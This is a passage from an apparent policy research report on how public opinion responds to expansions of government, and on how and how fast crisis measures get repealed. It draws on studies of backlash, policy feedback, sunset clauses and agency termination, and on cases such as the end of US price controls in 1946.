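Before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage across the United States in 2015, many commentators warned that moving too fast would turn the public against gay people. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) tested that prediction.

In the experiment, 2,402 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each received one of four news stories at random. In one invented story a state court legalised gay marriage, in another a state legislature did so, and a third described a gay pride parade. The fourth, about gun control, was the comparison. Participants then said how warmly they felt towards gay people, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

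Bishin and colleagues found no backlash, even among evangelical Christians and people who strongly favour social hierarchy. An invented story might be too weak to provoke anyone, so they also studied reactions to a real event. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down most of the federal Defense of Marriage Act and cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California. The researchers surveyed a new sample in the days after the rulings and compared it with people who had answered before them. The two groups did not differ in support for same-sex marriage, in how strongly they felt about it or in their warmth towards gay people.

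This is good evidence against a sudden mass reaction, but it doesn't rule out a thermostatic one. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), the same researchers define backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion. About 600 people read each story, so a percentage for one group could be off by about four points by chance, and the experiment would not detect shifts as small as those Ura estimates. A survey taken within days of a ruling also cannot detect a reaction that builds over months. Support for gay rights had been rising for decades, which makes gay rights an unusual issue for testing whether the public will ask for less.

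Some people did react to gay-rights rulings. *Protecting minority rights can undermine the legitimacy of the Supreme Court* (Zilis, 2018) used national survey data and found that these rulings made the Court seem less legitimate to people who dislike gay people. Like falling trust in a government, that is different from wanting less of the policy.

Bishin and colleagues later argued in *Elite Mobilization* (2020) that leaders had organised much of the opposition that looked like public backlash. If so, a large campaign against a measure doesn't show that most people have turned against it.

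### When a programme creates its own defenders

Policies can also build public support for themselves, which is the opposite of a thermostatic response. This is called self-reinforcing, or positive, feedback. When a programme pays benefits, recipients come to rely on it, which gives them a reason to defend it and a shared interest to organise around. Politicians learn that attacking the programme loses votes.

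A small change to the thermostatic equation shows what it does. Suppose that each extra dollar of spending raises the amount people want by c dollars, so that P* = A + cP, where A is the amount they would want without this effect. Then:

R = A − (1 − c)P

If c is zero, spending an extra $10 billion lowers the demand for more by $10 billion. If c is 0.5, demand falls by only $5 billion. If c is 1, demand doesn't change, and if c is above 1, each expansion makes people want more. Surveys can show only the net change in demand, so a weak reaction might mean that few people noticed the increase or that many came to depend on it.

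Social Security is the classic American example. Coggins and colleagues write that Republicans stopped opposing it after it became law and grew immensely popular, and even claimed that they would protect it better than Democrats. Public opinion on the program shows no reliable thermostatic movement. One reason may be that its popularity ended the party conflict that voters use as a cue to judge whether policy is moving too far. The pattern fits positive feedback, but it doesn't show that beneficiaries caused the program's popularity, since a pension that most people hope to receive might have been popular anyway.

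An attempt to repeal a policy can also bring out hidden support for it. Grossmann observed that opinion of Obama's health reform fell as Congress debated it, and that when Republicans later tried to repeal it, support for repeal started high and fell during the debate. Beneficiaries may have been defending what they had, or the public may have been reacting thermostatically to a policy that seemed about to move to the right, and either reaction would make repeal harder.

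Crisis expansions differ widely in how many people would lose from their repeal. Emergency payments to households or firms create many such people, while a ban on gatherings creates few. The public may not be grateful for a surveillance system at all, but the agencies that use it and the companies that supply it can still defend it. Their support wouldn't stop the public from reacting, but it would make the reaction less likely to succeed.

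### The dispute over democracy itself

Leaders sometimes use emergencies to weaken courts, legislatures and individual rights. If the public responded thermostatically to democracy, support for democracy would rise as leaders cut it back, giving people some protection. The political scientist Christopher Claassen reported such a response in 2020, using surveys from more than a hundred countries over nearly three decades, and published corrected figures in *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2023).

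In the corrected results, when a country's level of liberal democracy rose by one standard deviation, public support for democracy fell by 0.061 standard deviations in the same year (standard error 0.024). The total fall grew to 0.088 over the following years, or to 0.110 in a model that also controlled for corruption. Claassen attributed the reaction to checks on leaders and protections for individual and minority rights, rather than to elections.

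Nobody can observe a country's support for democracy directly, so Claassen estimated it by combining answers to many differently worded survey questions. The estimates could be well off where surveys were scarce. Tai, Hu and Solt (2022) pointed out in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty* that Claassen's analysis treated each estimate as exact. When they reran the same model using the whole range of plausible values for support, democracy and corruption in each country and year, the thermostatic effect was no longer statistically significant.

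Tai and colleagues increased the number of surveys from 1,376 to 1,889, covering 144 countries and up to 33 years, which could have narrowed those ranges, but they still found no significant effect. In *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change*, Hu, Tai and Solt (2024) tried 16 reasonable combinations of ways to code the answers and treat people who did not answer. None produced a significant lasting fall in support after democracy increased, and 11 produced a significant rise within three decades, which suggests that people may slowly come to value democracy by living under it.

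Claassen maintained the original conclusion, but the 2023 correction addressed two errors in the survey data, not the objection about measurement uncertainty. Although that objection is strong, it doesn't prove that the reaction is absent, because an effect as small as the one Claassen estimated could be too hard to detect with these surveys. Still, the evidence is too weak to count on public opinion swinging back towards democracy when a government uses an emergency to weaken it.

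### What to expect after a crisis expansion

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary politics, so these conditions are expectations about emergencies and not established rules.

- The reaction should be strong when people can see the measure, journalists keep covering it, the parties disagree about it, and one government is clearly responsible. The threat must also have passed, so that people no longer want the extra protection.
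- It should be weak or slow when the measure is technical, coverage stops soon after adoption, both parties support it, or several levels of government share responsibility. A measure that affects only a small group may also produce little change in national opinion, even if that group organises against it.
- There may be no reaction, or growing support, when people don't know that the measure exists, when the crisis has permanently raised the amount of government they want, or when enough of them have come to depend on what the measure provides.

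## How does a change in opinion become a repeal, and how long does it take?

Even when a majority tells pollsters that the government is doing too much, a crisis measure stays in force until it expires or someone withdraws it. Withdrawing it takes time, and people may change their minds again before it happens.

### Adaptation and replacement

Elections can turn public opinion into policy in two ways. In adaptation, politicians in office change course because they expect to lose votes if they don't. In replacement, voters remove them and elect people who want different policies. Adaptation can begin as soon as the polls shift, whereas replacement has to wait for an election.

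Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw studied both routes in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2017), using data on the American states from 1936 to 2014. They found that when a state's public was more liberal, its policies became more liberal in the following years, especially on social issues. Changes in party control of state government explained only a fraction of this shift, so they concluded that much of it came from incumbents adapting to public opinion.

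The response was very slow. In their model of social policy, each year's policy equals 0.935 times the previous year's policy plus a contribution from opinion. If opinion shifts once and stays where it is, 93.5 per cent of the remaining gap is still there a year later, which gives:

Share of the long-run effect reached after n years = 1 − 0.935^n

Half of the effect appears after ln(0.5) / ln(0.935), or about 10.3 years, and 95 per cent after ln(0.05) / ln(0.935), or nearly 45 years. Caughey and Warshaw describe these waits as more than a decade and about half a century. Roughly a quarter of the effect appears within a single four-year term.

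These times describe the average liberalism of a state's many policies. A state might repeal one hated law within months while the average hardly moves, or keep another permanently. The figures are a poor guide to how long any particular emergency power will last, but they suggest that a government's policies can differ from what the public wants for many years even when nothing unusual has gone wrong.

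Policy can respond faster than this without a change of government. McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle (2022), in *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections*, compared government spending as a share of GDP with opinion on taxes and spending in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Dutch spending responded strongly to opinion, with the largest effect after three years. McGann and colleagues attribute this response to bargaining among the parties in Dutch coalition governments rather than to one side replacing the other in office. They studied only two countries, so the difference between them may not come from their electoral systems.

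### What a repeal has to get through

In the United States, a repeal must normally get through several veto points, which are stages where somebody can stop a bill. It needs a majority in the House, enough votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster (usually 60 out of 100), and the president's signature. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. Bills that create new laws face the same veto points, but repeals do worse. Political scientists Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over a 60-year period, as Ragusa describes in *Undoing Past Policies*. Repeals were the least likely of five types of legislation to pass either chamber, after allowing for other features of the bills.

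Ragusa argues that a law is harder to repeal than to pass, partly because a repeal leaves much less to bargain over. The sponsors of a new law can adjust it, or trade favours on other bills, until they have a majority. A strict repeal offers only a choice between the current law and the situation before it. The people who benefit from the law have also had time to organise, and the party that passed it doesn't want to give its rivals a victory.

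Legislatures also have limited time for debate, and repealing a measure that slightly annoys many people will usually lose out to a budget deadline or a new emergency. If Congress does nothing, a permanent law stays in force even if nobody defends it, which is a great advantage to its supporters.

Ragusa notes that, short of formal repeal, Congress can amend a law, cut off its funding or fail to renew it, and that a president can undo some policies by administrative action. A crisis measure adopted by executive order may therefore be much easier to undo than one written into statute.

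### How a sunset clause changes the vote

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters assemble a coalition to keep it, so its opponents don't need to assemble one to repeal it, as they would with a permanent law.

In a hypothetical legislature with a single chamber of 100 members, all of whom vote, a bill needs 51 votes to pass, or 67 if the president vetoes it. The table shows how many members must support an existing measure for it to stay in force.

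| | President supports the measure | President opposes the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | 34 | 50 |
| Law with a sunset clause | 51 | 67 |

Suppose the measure passed with 70 votes during the emergency and its support has since fallen to 45. If the president still favours it, a permanent law survives because its 55 opponents are too few to override a veto. With the same votes, a law with a sunset clause lapses unless six opponents change sides.

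The sunset clause also means that supporters of an emergency power, rather than its opponents, have to find time on a crowded agenda for a vote. If everyone forgets the power and no one renews it before the deadline, it expires.

In practice, the default of expiry can be weaker than the law suggests. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower spending, complains in *reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs* that federal programmes often receive money after their legal authorisation has lapsed. In those cases, legislators have kept funding the programme through the budget without renewing its authorisation.

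A sunset clause also does little to end a measure with strong beneficiaries. In a Niskanen Center interview about a Democratic spending bill, Eric Patashnik advised that if Democrats could afford only temporary versions of some programmes, they should put the short dates on the ones most likely to build a constituency. Older people who had received dental benefits for a few years, for example, would press Congress to continue them, even under Republicans. By the same reasoning, sunset clauses should work best on measures that burden many people and give few of them a reason to lobby for renewal, as many emergency restrictions do.

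### How often governments end agencies, programmes and laws

Government agencies end more often than many people believe. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 American agencies created from 1946 onwards, and 251 of them (59 per cent) had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis's article gives 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* correctly reported 59. An older study by Herbert Kaufman had seemed to confirm that agencies last for ever, because only 27 of its 421 agencies had ended. Lewis objected that Kaufman had left out agencies created after 1923 and ended before 1973, which biased the sample towards survivors.

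The figure makes government look more fragile than it is. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if the staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis accepts that governments rarely give up the functions themselves.

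A study of federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) found much lower termination rates. As Patashnik summarised it for the Niskanen Center, a programme in its first ten years had about a 1 per cent chance of being terminated each year, and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing substantially. About 15 per cent of programmes were terminated within 20 years. At 4 to 5 per cent a year, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would end or change substantially within a decade. A crisis expansion is therefore much more likely to be altered than abolished.

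Ragusa and Birkhead assembled a list of Congress's repeals of major laws from 1877 to 2012. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*, the risk of repeal rises until the fifth Congress after a law's passage, about ten years on, and then declines, falling to 4 per cent after 40 years.

Both studies find that a law is at high risk of repeal in its first decade, probably for the same reason. Its opponents still remember losing, and few people have arranged their lives around it. The risk may rise during those years because opponents need time to win elections, but beneficiaries organise over the same period. If opponents take too long to win office, the law will already be hard to repeal.

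### What a new governing majority does

Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination in any given year was about 67 per cent higher if the sitting president and the president at its creation came from different parties. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Lewis put the increase from a complete switch, from one party's unified government to the other's, at 236 per cent, but got that figure by adding the separate effects. The effects multiply in this kind of model, so the published coefficients imply a risk nearly five times as high as for an agency under divided government with no change of party.

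Agencies that Congress created by statute were also about half as likely to end in a given year as agencies created by executive action, and the coefficient for agencies designed to be temporary implies more than three and a half times the usual risk of ending. Emergency bodies are often both created by executive action and designed to be temporary, so they should be among the easiest parts of government to close, unless someone first gives them a permanent legal basis.

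Repeals of major laws follow a similar pattern, but winning an election is not enough. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), Ragusa reports that repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has just come to power after a long time in the minority. Such a party has a backlog of laws it wants to undo. The Republicans who took Congress in 1995 fit this description, and over the next few years Congress repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare programme and the Glass–Steagall limits on banks. Ragusa and Birkhead's model also shows that Congress often repeals laws made for a war soon after the war ends.

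Patashnik cited a finding by Ragusa and Birkhead that a law supported by the whole majority party and nobody else is more likely to be repealed than one supported by half of each party. Crisis measures that both parties supported may therefore lack the angry opposition party that a repeal usually needs.

This evidence seems to conflict with Caughey and Warshaw's finding that incumbents do much of the adapting. Both could hold if incumbents follow opinion mainly by changing what they do next, and leave it to their rivals to repeal what they have already done. A governor can stop extending a programme without admitting a mistake, but repealing it looks like admitting one. The studies also cover different institutions, state governments in one case and Congress in the other, which may explain part of the difference.

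The studies by Lewis and by Ragusa and Birkhead show that party turnover makes the termination of agencies and laws more likely, but not that the public wanted them gone. Voters might have changed the government because of a recession, and the new majority might then have abolished an agency that most people had never heard of. Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix genuine problems.

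### Organised opponents after the vote

Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) explains how a policy can create its own opposition. According to the New Books Network summary, policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. The groups that lost the original vote then reorganise. They can go to court, lobby the officials who write the detailed rules, or work through state governments. They need to win in only one of these places to weaken the measure.

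This gives organised groups an advantage over a general shift in opinion. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that polls taken when a law passes are not a very reliable guide to whether it will last, and that interest group mobilisation tends to matter most in the long run. Interest groups notice costs hidden in a regulation or the tax code that most voters miss. On a prominent subject such as health care, public opinion may still matter.

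The Affordable Care Act shows how much organised opponents can remove without a repeal. According to the publisher's summary of *Congress in Reverse* (2020), by Ragusa and Birkhead, there were more than fifty symbolic repeal votes in the six years before Republicans gained full control of the government in 2017. Republicans then failed to repeal most of the law, but Congress reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero and repealed a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to restrain costs. Scheffler (2024) calls the lost provisions "ghosts" of the law and notes that some never took effect and others vanished with remarkably little fanfare. Patashnik observed that people had liked the protection for those with existing illnesses from the start and disliked the insurance requirement. The protection survived and the requirement lost its force, so opinion may have influenced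 which parts organised opponents could defeat.

Long campaigns can also end in complete success or complete failure. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal American domestic measures:

| Measure | Drive to repeal it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of alcohol, ratified in 1919 | Support grew gradually in the 1920s and soared in the early 1930s | Repealed in 1933 |
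| Section 14(b) of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets states pass "right-to-work" laws that weaken unions | Democratic platforms attacked all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980 | Still in force |
| Affordable Care Act of 2010 | Republicans campaigned against it until a final attempt in 2017 | Mostly survived |

Mayhew and Yan chose these cases because the conflicts were extreme, so they don't show how long an ordinary repeal takes. Still, Prohibition lasted 14 years despite powerful opponents from the beginning and serious enforcement problems. All three conflicts set rural states against urban states. A national majority against a measure may fail to repeal it if the measure's supporters control enough states or Senate seats.

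### Immigration since 2024

American opinion on immigration has recently changed much faster than any of these timetables. Gallup asks whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. The share wanting a decrease rose from 28 per cent in 2020 to 55 per cent in June 2024, after record numbers of illegal crossings at the Mexican border. By June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency promising mass deportations, the share had fallen to 30 per cent.

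The question asks about immigration relative to its current level, so part of the fall can be explained without people changing their views. Crossings had dropped steeply, and some people who wanted less immigration in 2024 may have felt that they had got it. The change among Republicans is consistent with this explanation, as the share wanting a decrease fell from 88 per cent to 48 per cent while a president they supported was in office.

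In the same Gallup surveys, support for hiring significantly more border agents fell from 76 per cent to 59 per cent, and support for deporting everyone living in the country illegally fell from 47 per cent to 38 per cent. The deportation question describes a fixed policy, so the drop in support suggests that some people had lowered the amount of enforcement they wanted, perhaps after seeing what it involved, as well as reacting to how much there was.

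Policy moved in the opposite direction from public opinion. On 4 July 2025, about a week after Gallup finished its interviews, Trump signed a budget law that gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people, roughly $75 billion on top of its ordinary budget of about $10 billion a year. Opinion had swung within a year, but the law lets the agency spend the money until 30 September 2029, more than four years after the signing. The funding therefore needed no renewal vote in 2026, and taking it back would have required either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The budget is an incomplete measure of enforcement, because an administration can arrest fewer people without returning any money.

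Public opinion moved much as the thermostatic model predicts in this case, though one swing on one issue is not enough to separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of fewer border crossings or a new president. The government did not respond in the same way. Republicans had won the 2024 election partly on public demand for more enforcement, and they were still acting on that demand after it had begun to fade.

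### Why delay can cause overshoot

McGann and colleagues found something similar in the United Kingdom, where spending could move in the opposite direction to public opinion for a long time. Voters who doubted that the opposition could manage the economy kept re-electing a government whose policy changes they no longer wanted. Eventually they replaced it, and the new government began to overcorrect.

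A simple equation shows how delay alone can produce this. With P and P* as before, let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the time it takes for a gap between them to affect what the government does:

dP/dt = k(P* − P(t − τ))

The left-hand side is how fast policy changes. The right-hand side is the gap τ years ago multiplied by k, which measures how strongly the government responds. If k is 0.5 a year and policy was 20 units too high τ years ago, the government now cuts at 10 units a year, whatever the gap is today.

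The behaviour depends on k and τ multiplied together:

- If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), policy approaches the preferred level smoothly.
- If kτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), policy overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings shrink.
- If kτ is greater than π/2, the swings grow. At exactly π/2 they stay the same size.

If x is the gap P − P*, then dx/dt = −k x(t − τ). The first boundary is where smooth solutions of the form x = e^(λt), with a constant growth rate λ, stop existing. Such a solution requires λτ × e^(λτ) = −kτ. The left-hand side can never fall below −1/e, so there is no solution once kτ exceeds 1/e. The second boundary is where a steady swing, x = cos(ωt), satisfies the equation. This happens when ω = k and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, which means kτ = π/2.

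Suppose an emergency has left policy at 120 when the public prefers 100, and that both levels have been constant for long enough for the government to know about the gap. With k at 0.5 a year, three different delays give these paths:

| Delay (τ) | kτ | Policy after 2 years | Policy after 4 years | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 105 | 101 | It settles at 100 without going below |
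| 2 years | 1 | 100 | 90 | It rises to about 105 in year 9, then swings less and less |
| 4 years | 2 | 100 | 80 | It falls to 70 in year 6 and climbs to about 142 in year 14 |

In the second case, policy reaches the preferred level after exactly two years, but the government is still responding to the old gap of 20. It keeps cutting for two more years, which leaves policy 10 units too low. The public then wants more, and the government takes time to notice that too.

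These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from any estimate. Real governments can't cut a programme below zero, and courts, budgets and elections would interrupt swings as large as those in the last row. The equation also holds P* fixed, although emergencies and economic growth change it.

The equation also distinguishes delay from slowness. A government that responds weakly but promptly has a small k and a short τ, so it takes years to reach the preferred level but never overshoots. Caughey and Warshaw's coefficient would correspond to a k of roughly 0.07 a year. Overshoot would then begin only if the delay exceeded five years, and the swings would grow only if it exceeded 23. Overshoot is a greater danger when opponents wait a long time for power and then act forcefully, as a cohesive new majority with a backlog of repeals might do. If they wait even longer, the beneficiaries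 may have become strong enough to prevent any correction. The equation excludes this possibility because the government in it always responds eventually.

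## What ended wartime controls?

American price controls are a good case for studying how public opinion leads to repeal, because pollsters asked about them before they ended and the official decisions have exact dates. Most Americans apparently still wanted the controls when they lapsed in June 1946. By October, after Congress had weakened the law and meat had disappeared from the shops, most had turned against them.

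### What the Office of Price Administration did

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Price Administration (OPA) in August 1941, and a law of 30 January 1942 made it an independent agency. It could cap prices and ration goods such as meat, sugar, coffee, petrol and shoes. At its peak it froze almost 90 per cent of retail food prices, according to Nuremberg.media's *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration* (2021).

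The controls held prices down during the war. Living costs for families on low and moderate incomes rose only 12 per cent, or about 3.3 per cent a year, between May 1942, when the first general freeze began, and January 1946, according to Elrod's *Full Employment Without Inflation*. *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy* (1996), a history of the demobilisation, summarises the debate among economists. Hugh Rockoff, in *Drastic Measures*, concluded that the controls worked, at least during the war, and without a massive bureaucracy. Paul Evans agreed that they curbed inflation but thought a tight monetary policy would have done the same with higher output and employment.

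The Truman administration had no detailed plans when Japan surrendered in August 1945. Officials disagreed about whether price controls would help or hinder the return to peace, and whether inflation or unemployment was the greater danger. The government soon dropped most of its direct controls on production. The *Seventeenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1946* (1946) from the Office of Price Administration (OPA) explained that higher prices then became the main way to get scarce goods made. OPA therefore had to allow more increases. Strikes added to the pressure to raise prices. In February 1946 steelworkers won a large pay rise, and the government let steelmakers charge $5 a ton more.

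Inflation was accelerating before the controls lapsed. Consumer prices rose 4.1 per cent in the 34 months to March 1946, or about 0.12 per cent a month, and 2.4 per cent in the next three months, or 0.8 per cent a month (Office of Price Administration, *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946*, 1946). The agency was defending its own record, but the figures came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

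### The lapse and the weaker law

OPA's authority ran until 30 June 1946. That April the House passed an extension that stripped the agency of much of its power, and letters of protest poured in. Senator Robert Taft alone received 10,000, according to Time's *The Voice of Reuben*, and two farm lobbyists who had pressed the House to act told a Senate committee that the House had gone a little too far.

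The final bill was still weak because an amendment by Taft tied manufacturers' prices to their profits in 1941, a prosperous year, plus any later rise in costs. Truman vetoed the bill on 29 June. His message to the House, held by the Truman Library, said the bill offered a choice between "inflation with a statute and inflation without one". The House sustained the veto by 38 votes. Time reported that a temporary extension of the old law needed unanimous consent in the Senate and one Texan senator objected, so the controls ended at midnight on 30 June.

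They were off for 25 days. In that time food prices rose 14 per cent and the cost of living about 6 per cent. Truman signed a replacement, *Public Law 548*, on 25 July. It revived OPA until 30 June 1947 at the latest and made its remaining controls easier to remove:

- Meat, milk and grain stayed free of controls until 20 August. A new three-member Price Decontrol Board then had to keep them free unless it found that prices had risen unreasonably, that supplies were short, that controls were enforceable and that they would serve the public interest.
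- From September, other farm products lost their price ceilings each month unless the secretary of agriculture certified that they were scarce.
- OPA had to free all non-farm goods of little importance to living or business costs by the end of 1946.
- Industry committees could petition for the release of their products and appeal to the Board if officials refused.

Producers who had failed to abolish price control outright could now attack it one product at a time, much as one would expect from Patashnik's account of countermobilisation.

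### The meat shortage

While meat was free of controls, ranchers rushed animals to market in case the ceilings came back. At one point the line of trucks waiting to unload at Omaha was four miles long, according to Time's *Leveling Off?*. The ceilings came back, and by October the shops were empty and some hospitals were feeding their patients horsemeat.

Truman blamed the meat shortage on the summer's slaughter. In his account, farmers had sold cattle in July and August that they would normally have fattened for the autumn, so a shortage was bound to follow whether or not controls returned. Stein (1946), reporting from New York, agreed that Americans had eaten three to four months' supply of meat in two months, but also accused the big meat companies of hoarding meat in freezing plants so that voters would blame the government. In BackStory's *Where's the Beef?*, the historian Meg Jacobs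 similarly describes the industry as going on strike, with slaughter 80 per cent below its level a year earlier.

Both explanations are plausible, and both depend on sellers' guesses about when controls would end. Suppose a seller thinks there is a probability q that the ceiling will soon go. Let Δ be the extra money the animal would then fetch and h the cost of keeping it until then. Waiting pays on average if:

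q × Δ > h

In an invented example, decontrol would add $30 to the price of a steer, and keeping the steer until then costs $10. The seller should wait if the chance of decontrol is better than one in three. Cattle also gain weight while their owner waits, which lowers the real cost. The July law raised the chance of decontrol by setting a final date and creating a procedure for early release. Each seller who waited made the shortage worse and voters angrier, which raised the chance again and gave other sellers more reason to wait. The expectation that a control will end soon can therefore cause it to fail.

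Democratic politicians wanted meat controls eased before the election. John McCormack, the House majority leader, asked for a 60-day suspension of meat price ceilings, which would have lasted until after polling day. Time reported that Truman refused, saying the public was wrong to blame price control for the shortage. But on 14 October, three weeks before the vote, Truman announced on the radio that he would end meat controls and speed up the removal of other controls. The Republicans still gained 54 House seats on 5 November and won control of both chambers.

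Almost all foods were already free of price controls when Truman issued his statement of 9 November, published by the Truman Library. The price administrator had advised that keeping the remaining controls would distort production and divert goods. If the government had capped only the prices of building materials, for example, firms would have used the same raw materials to make products with no price cap.

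### When opinion turned

*The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), a compilation of published results, includes two surveys from 1945. The table lists them and later evidence alongside the main events.

| Date | Event | Evidence on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Japan surrenders | 74% against removing all price ceilings, 16% in favour |
| October 1945 | Return to civilian production | 72% against, 21% in favour |
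| April to June 1946 | House weakens the extension bill; controls lapse | Letters and telegrams mostly support controls |
| July and August 1946 | Prices jump; weaker law passes | Reports of angry protests about prices |
| Early October 1946 | Meat shortage | Less than half want to keep price controls; 53% want them off meat |
| 14 October 1946 | Truman frees meat | |
| 5 November 1946 | Republicans win Congress | |
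| 9 November 1946 | Truman ends most other controls | |

Both October 1946 figures come from Gallup. *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy* dates the first to 5 October and notes that support had never before fallen below half. Time reported the second less than four weeks before the election, and thought it was enough to convince any politician that the public sided with the Republicans on meat.

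Opinion therefore turned before Truman's decisions in October and November, but probably after the lapse in June. The date is uncertain because this report has no survey figures for the months between October 1945 and October 1946. Letters and telegrams can't fill that gap, and at least one informal count had the opposite result. George Schwabe, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, reported in *Public Opinion on the O.P.A* (1946) that most of the constituents he polled opposed extending OPA. Pollsters in the 1940s also filled quotas of different kinds of people instead of choosing at random, so differences of a few points may not reflect real differences in opinion.

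This timing doesn't fit the thermostatic model very well. The July protests do fit, since people wanted more control once the government had less of it. But the government controlled far fewer prices in October 1946 than in August 1945, and support for control was also much lower. The model fits this only if the preferred level of control, P*, fell even faster than actual control did.

P* probably did fall. Gallup's question about keeping or abolishing price control comes close to measuring P* directly, and people had a new reason to answer "abolish". In 1945 controls had meant stable prices, and when Gallup asked that October about the coming year's most important problem, people named jobs and strikes, and prices were not among the common answers. A year later, controls seemed to be causing a meat shortage. The model takes changes in P* as given, so it largely doesn't explain a shift that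 occurs because the public decides a policy has stopped working.

### Fatigue, lobbying and failing controls

*New Faces of 1946*, by the historian William Leuchtenburg in Smithsonian Magazine, describes Americans as sick of controls they had resisted even in wartime. *The 1946 Voter Revolt Against Government Regulation* (Anderson, 1991) treats the election as a rejection of regulation itself. Some of what people did supports this view. The president of the Omaha stockyards claimed that 80 per cent of consumers were already paying more than the legal price for meat before controls lapsed. The stockyards had an interest in saying so, but many people plainly wanted everyone else to obey the controls while they got around them to buy meat.

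Judging by the polls, fatigue played a smaller part. Between August and October 1945, the share who would keep both wage and price controls fell from 77 to 67 per cent, but seven of those ten points went to "no opinion", and the share who wanted to end both rose only from 18 to 21 per cent. Leuchtenburg cites a *Fortune* survey in which people who switched from the Democrats in 1944 to the Republicans in 1946 were more liberal than the Democrats who stayed. The switchers were probably annoyed about shortages and prices rather than opposed to government in general.

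Lobbying explains the early stages better. Congress weakened price control while most available evidence suggested that the public supported it, and the new law then made it profitable to hold goods back. But producers could not lift the ceilings themselves. They needed Truman to give way, and he did so only after voters had begun to blame the government for the shortage.

By November the controls were failing. The New Zealand editorial in The Press gave the election little weight. It argued that only a Democratic victory large enough to overcome the party's own dissidents could have saved the controls, and that such a victory was impossible. Rockoff judged wartime price control favourably, which suggests that it failed because of the conditions of 1946, including the law Congress had written, and would not have failed under all conditions.

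These explanations work best in sequence. Producers and their allies in Congress weakened the law, the weak law helped to create the shortage, the shortage angered the public, and that anger moved Truman to act. The evidence for the last step is unusually direct. In September, Connecticut's House members wrote to Truman that voters would talk about nothing except meat, according to Time's *The Beefsteak Election*. Truman then drafted, but did not deliver, a speech for 14 October accusing Americans of deserting their president for "a piece of beef, a side of bacon".

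By the attribution test, public opinion had a substantial influence on the October decision, some on the November decision and almost none on the lapse in June. But the July law would have ended general price control by 30 June 1947 anyway, so public anger brought the end forward by less than nine months.

### The First World War and Britain

Other wartime measures ended at very different speeds.

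| Measure | Began | Ended | Reversal lag | Time after the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal control of US railways | December 1917 | 1 March 1920 | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months |
| US Sedition Act | May 1918 | 3 March 1921 | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 4 months |
| US price control (most goods) | January 1942 | 9 November 1946 | 4 years 9 months | 1 year 3 months |
| British identity cards | September 1939 | 21 February 1952 | 12 years 5 months | 6 years 6 months |
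| British food rationing | January 1940 | 4 July 1954 | 14 years 6 months | 8 years 11 months |

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways to relieve wartime congestion. The law governing federal control required the government to return them within 21 months of a peace treaty, so return was the default from the start. In December 1918 the railways' federal director, William McAdoo, asked Congress for five more years of control, but Congress did not grant the extension. The railway unions wanted the government to buy the lines permanently. Wilson returned the railways on the date he had announced, under a new law that Congress passed in February 1920. There were no national opinion polls then, and the terms of the original law are enough to explain most of what happened.

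The Sedition Act had made it a crime to use "disloyal" or abusive language about the government, the constitution or the armed forces. Congress repealed it in a resolution that also ended many other wartime laws, which Wilson signed on his last full day in office. (Some histories date the repeal to December 1920.) Some evidence suggests that opinion mattered in this case. Early in 1920 a proposal for a peacetime sedition law failed after newspapers and trade unions opposed it, and that May a group of prominent lawyers condemned the Justice Department's mass arrests of suspected radicals. But these were organised critics, and nobody measured wider public opinion.

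British identity cards lasted much longer, partly because officials found new uses for them. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The High Court upheld his conviction the following June, but the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a law meant for wartime security. The Conservatives won the election that October, and in February 1952 their health minister, Harry Crookshank, abolished the duty to carry a card. Willcock's case and the campaign around it had made the cards an embarrassment, but the new government also wanted to save money and staff, so public opinion was only one of its reasons.

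There is more evidence of public discontent about rationing. NORC's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) reports that 43 per cent of Britons were dissatisfied with the Labour government's record in October 1946, chiefly because of inefficiency, red tape and too many controls. By March 1947, after a winter of severe fuel shortages, the share had risen to 54 per cent. These figures do not mean that most people wanted rationing to end. In June 1945, 48 per cent had rejected the idea that private enterprise and the removal of all government controls were the best way to provide jobs.

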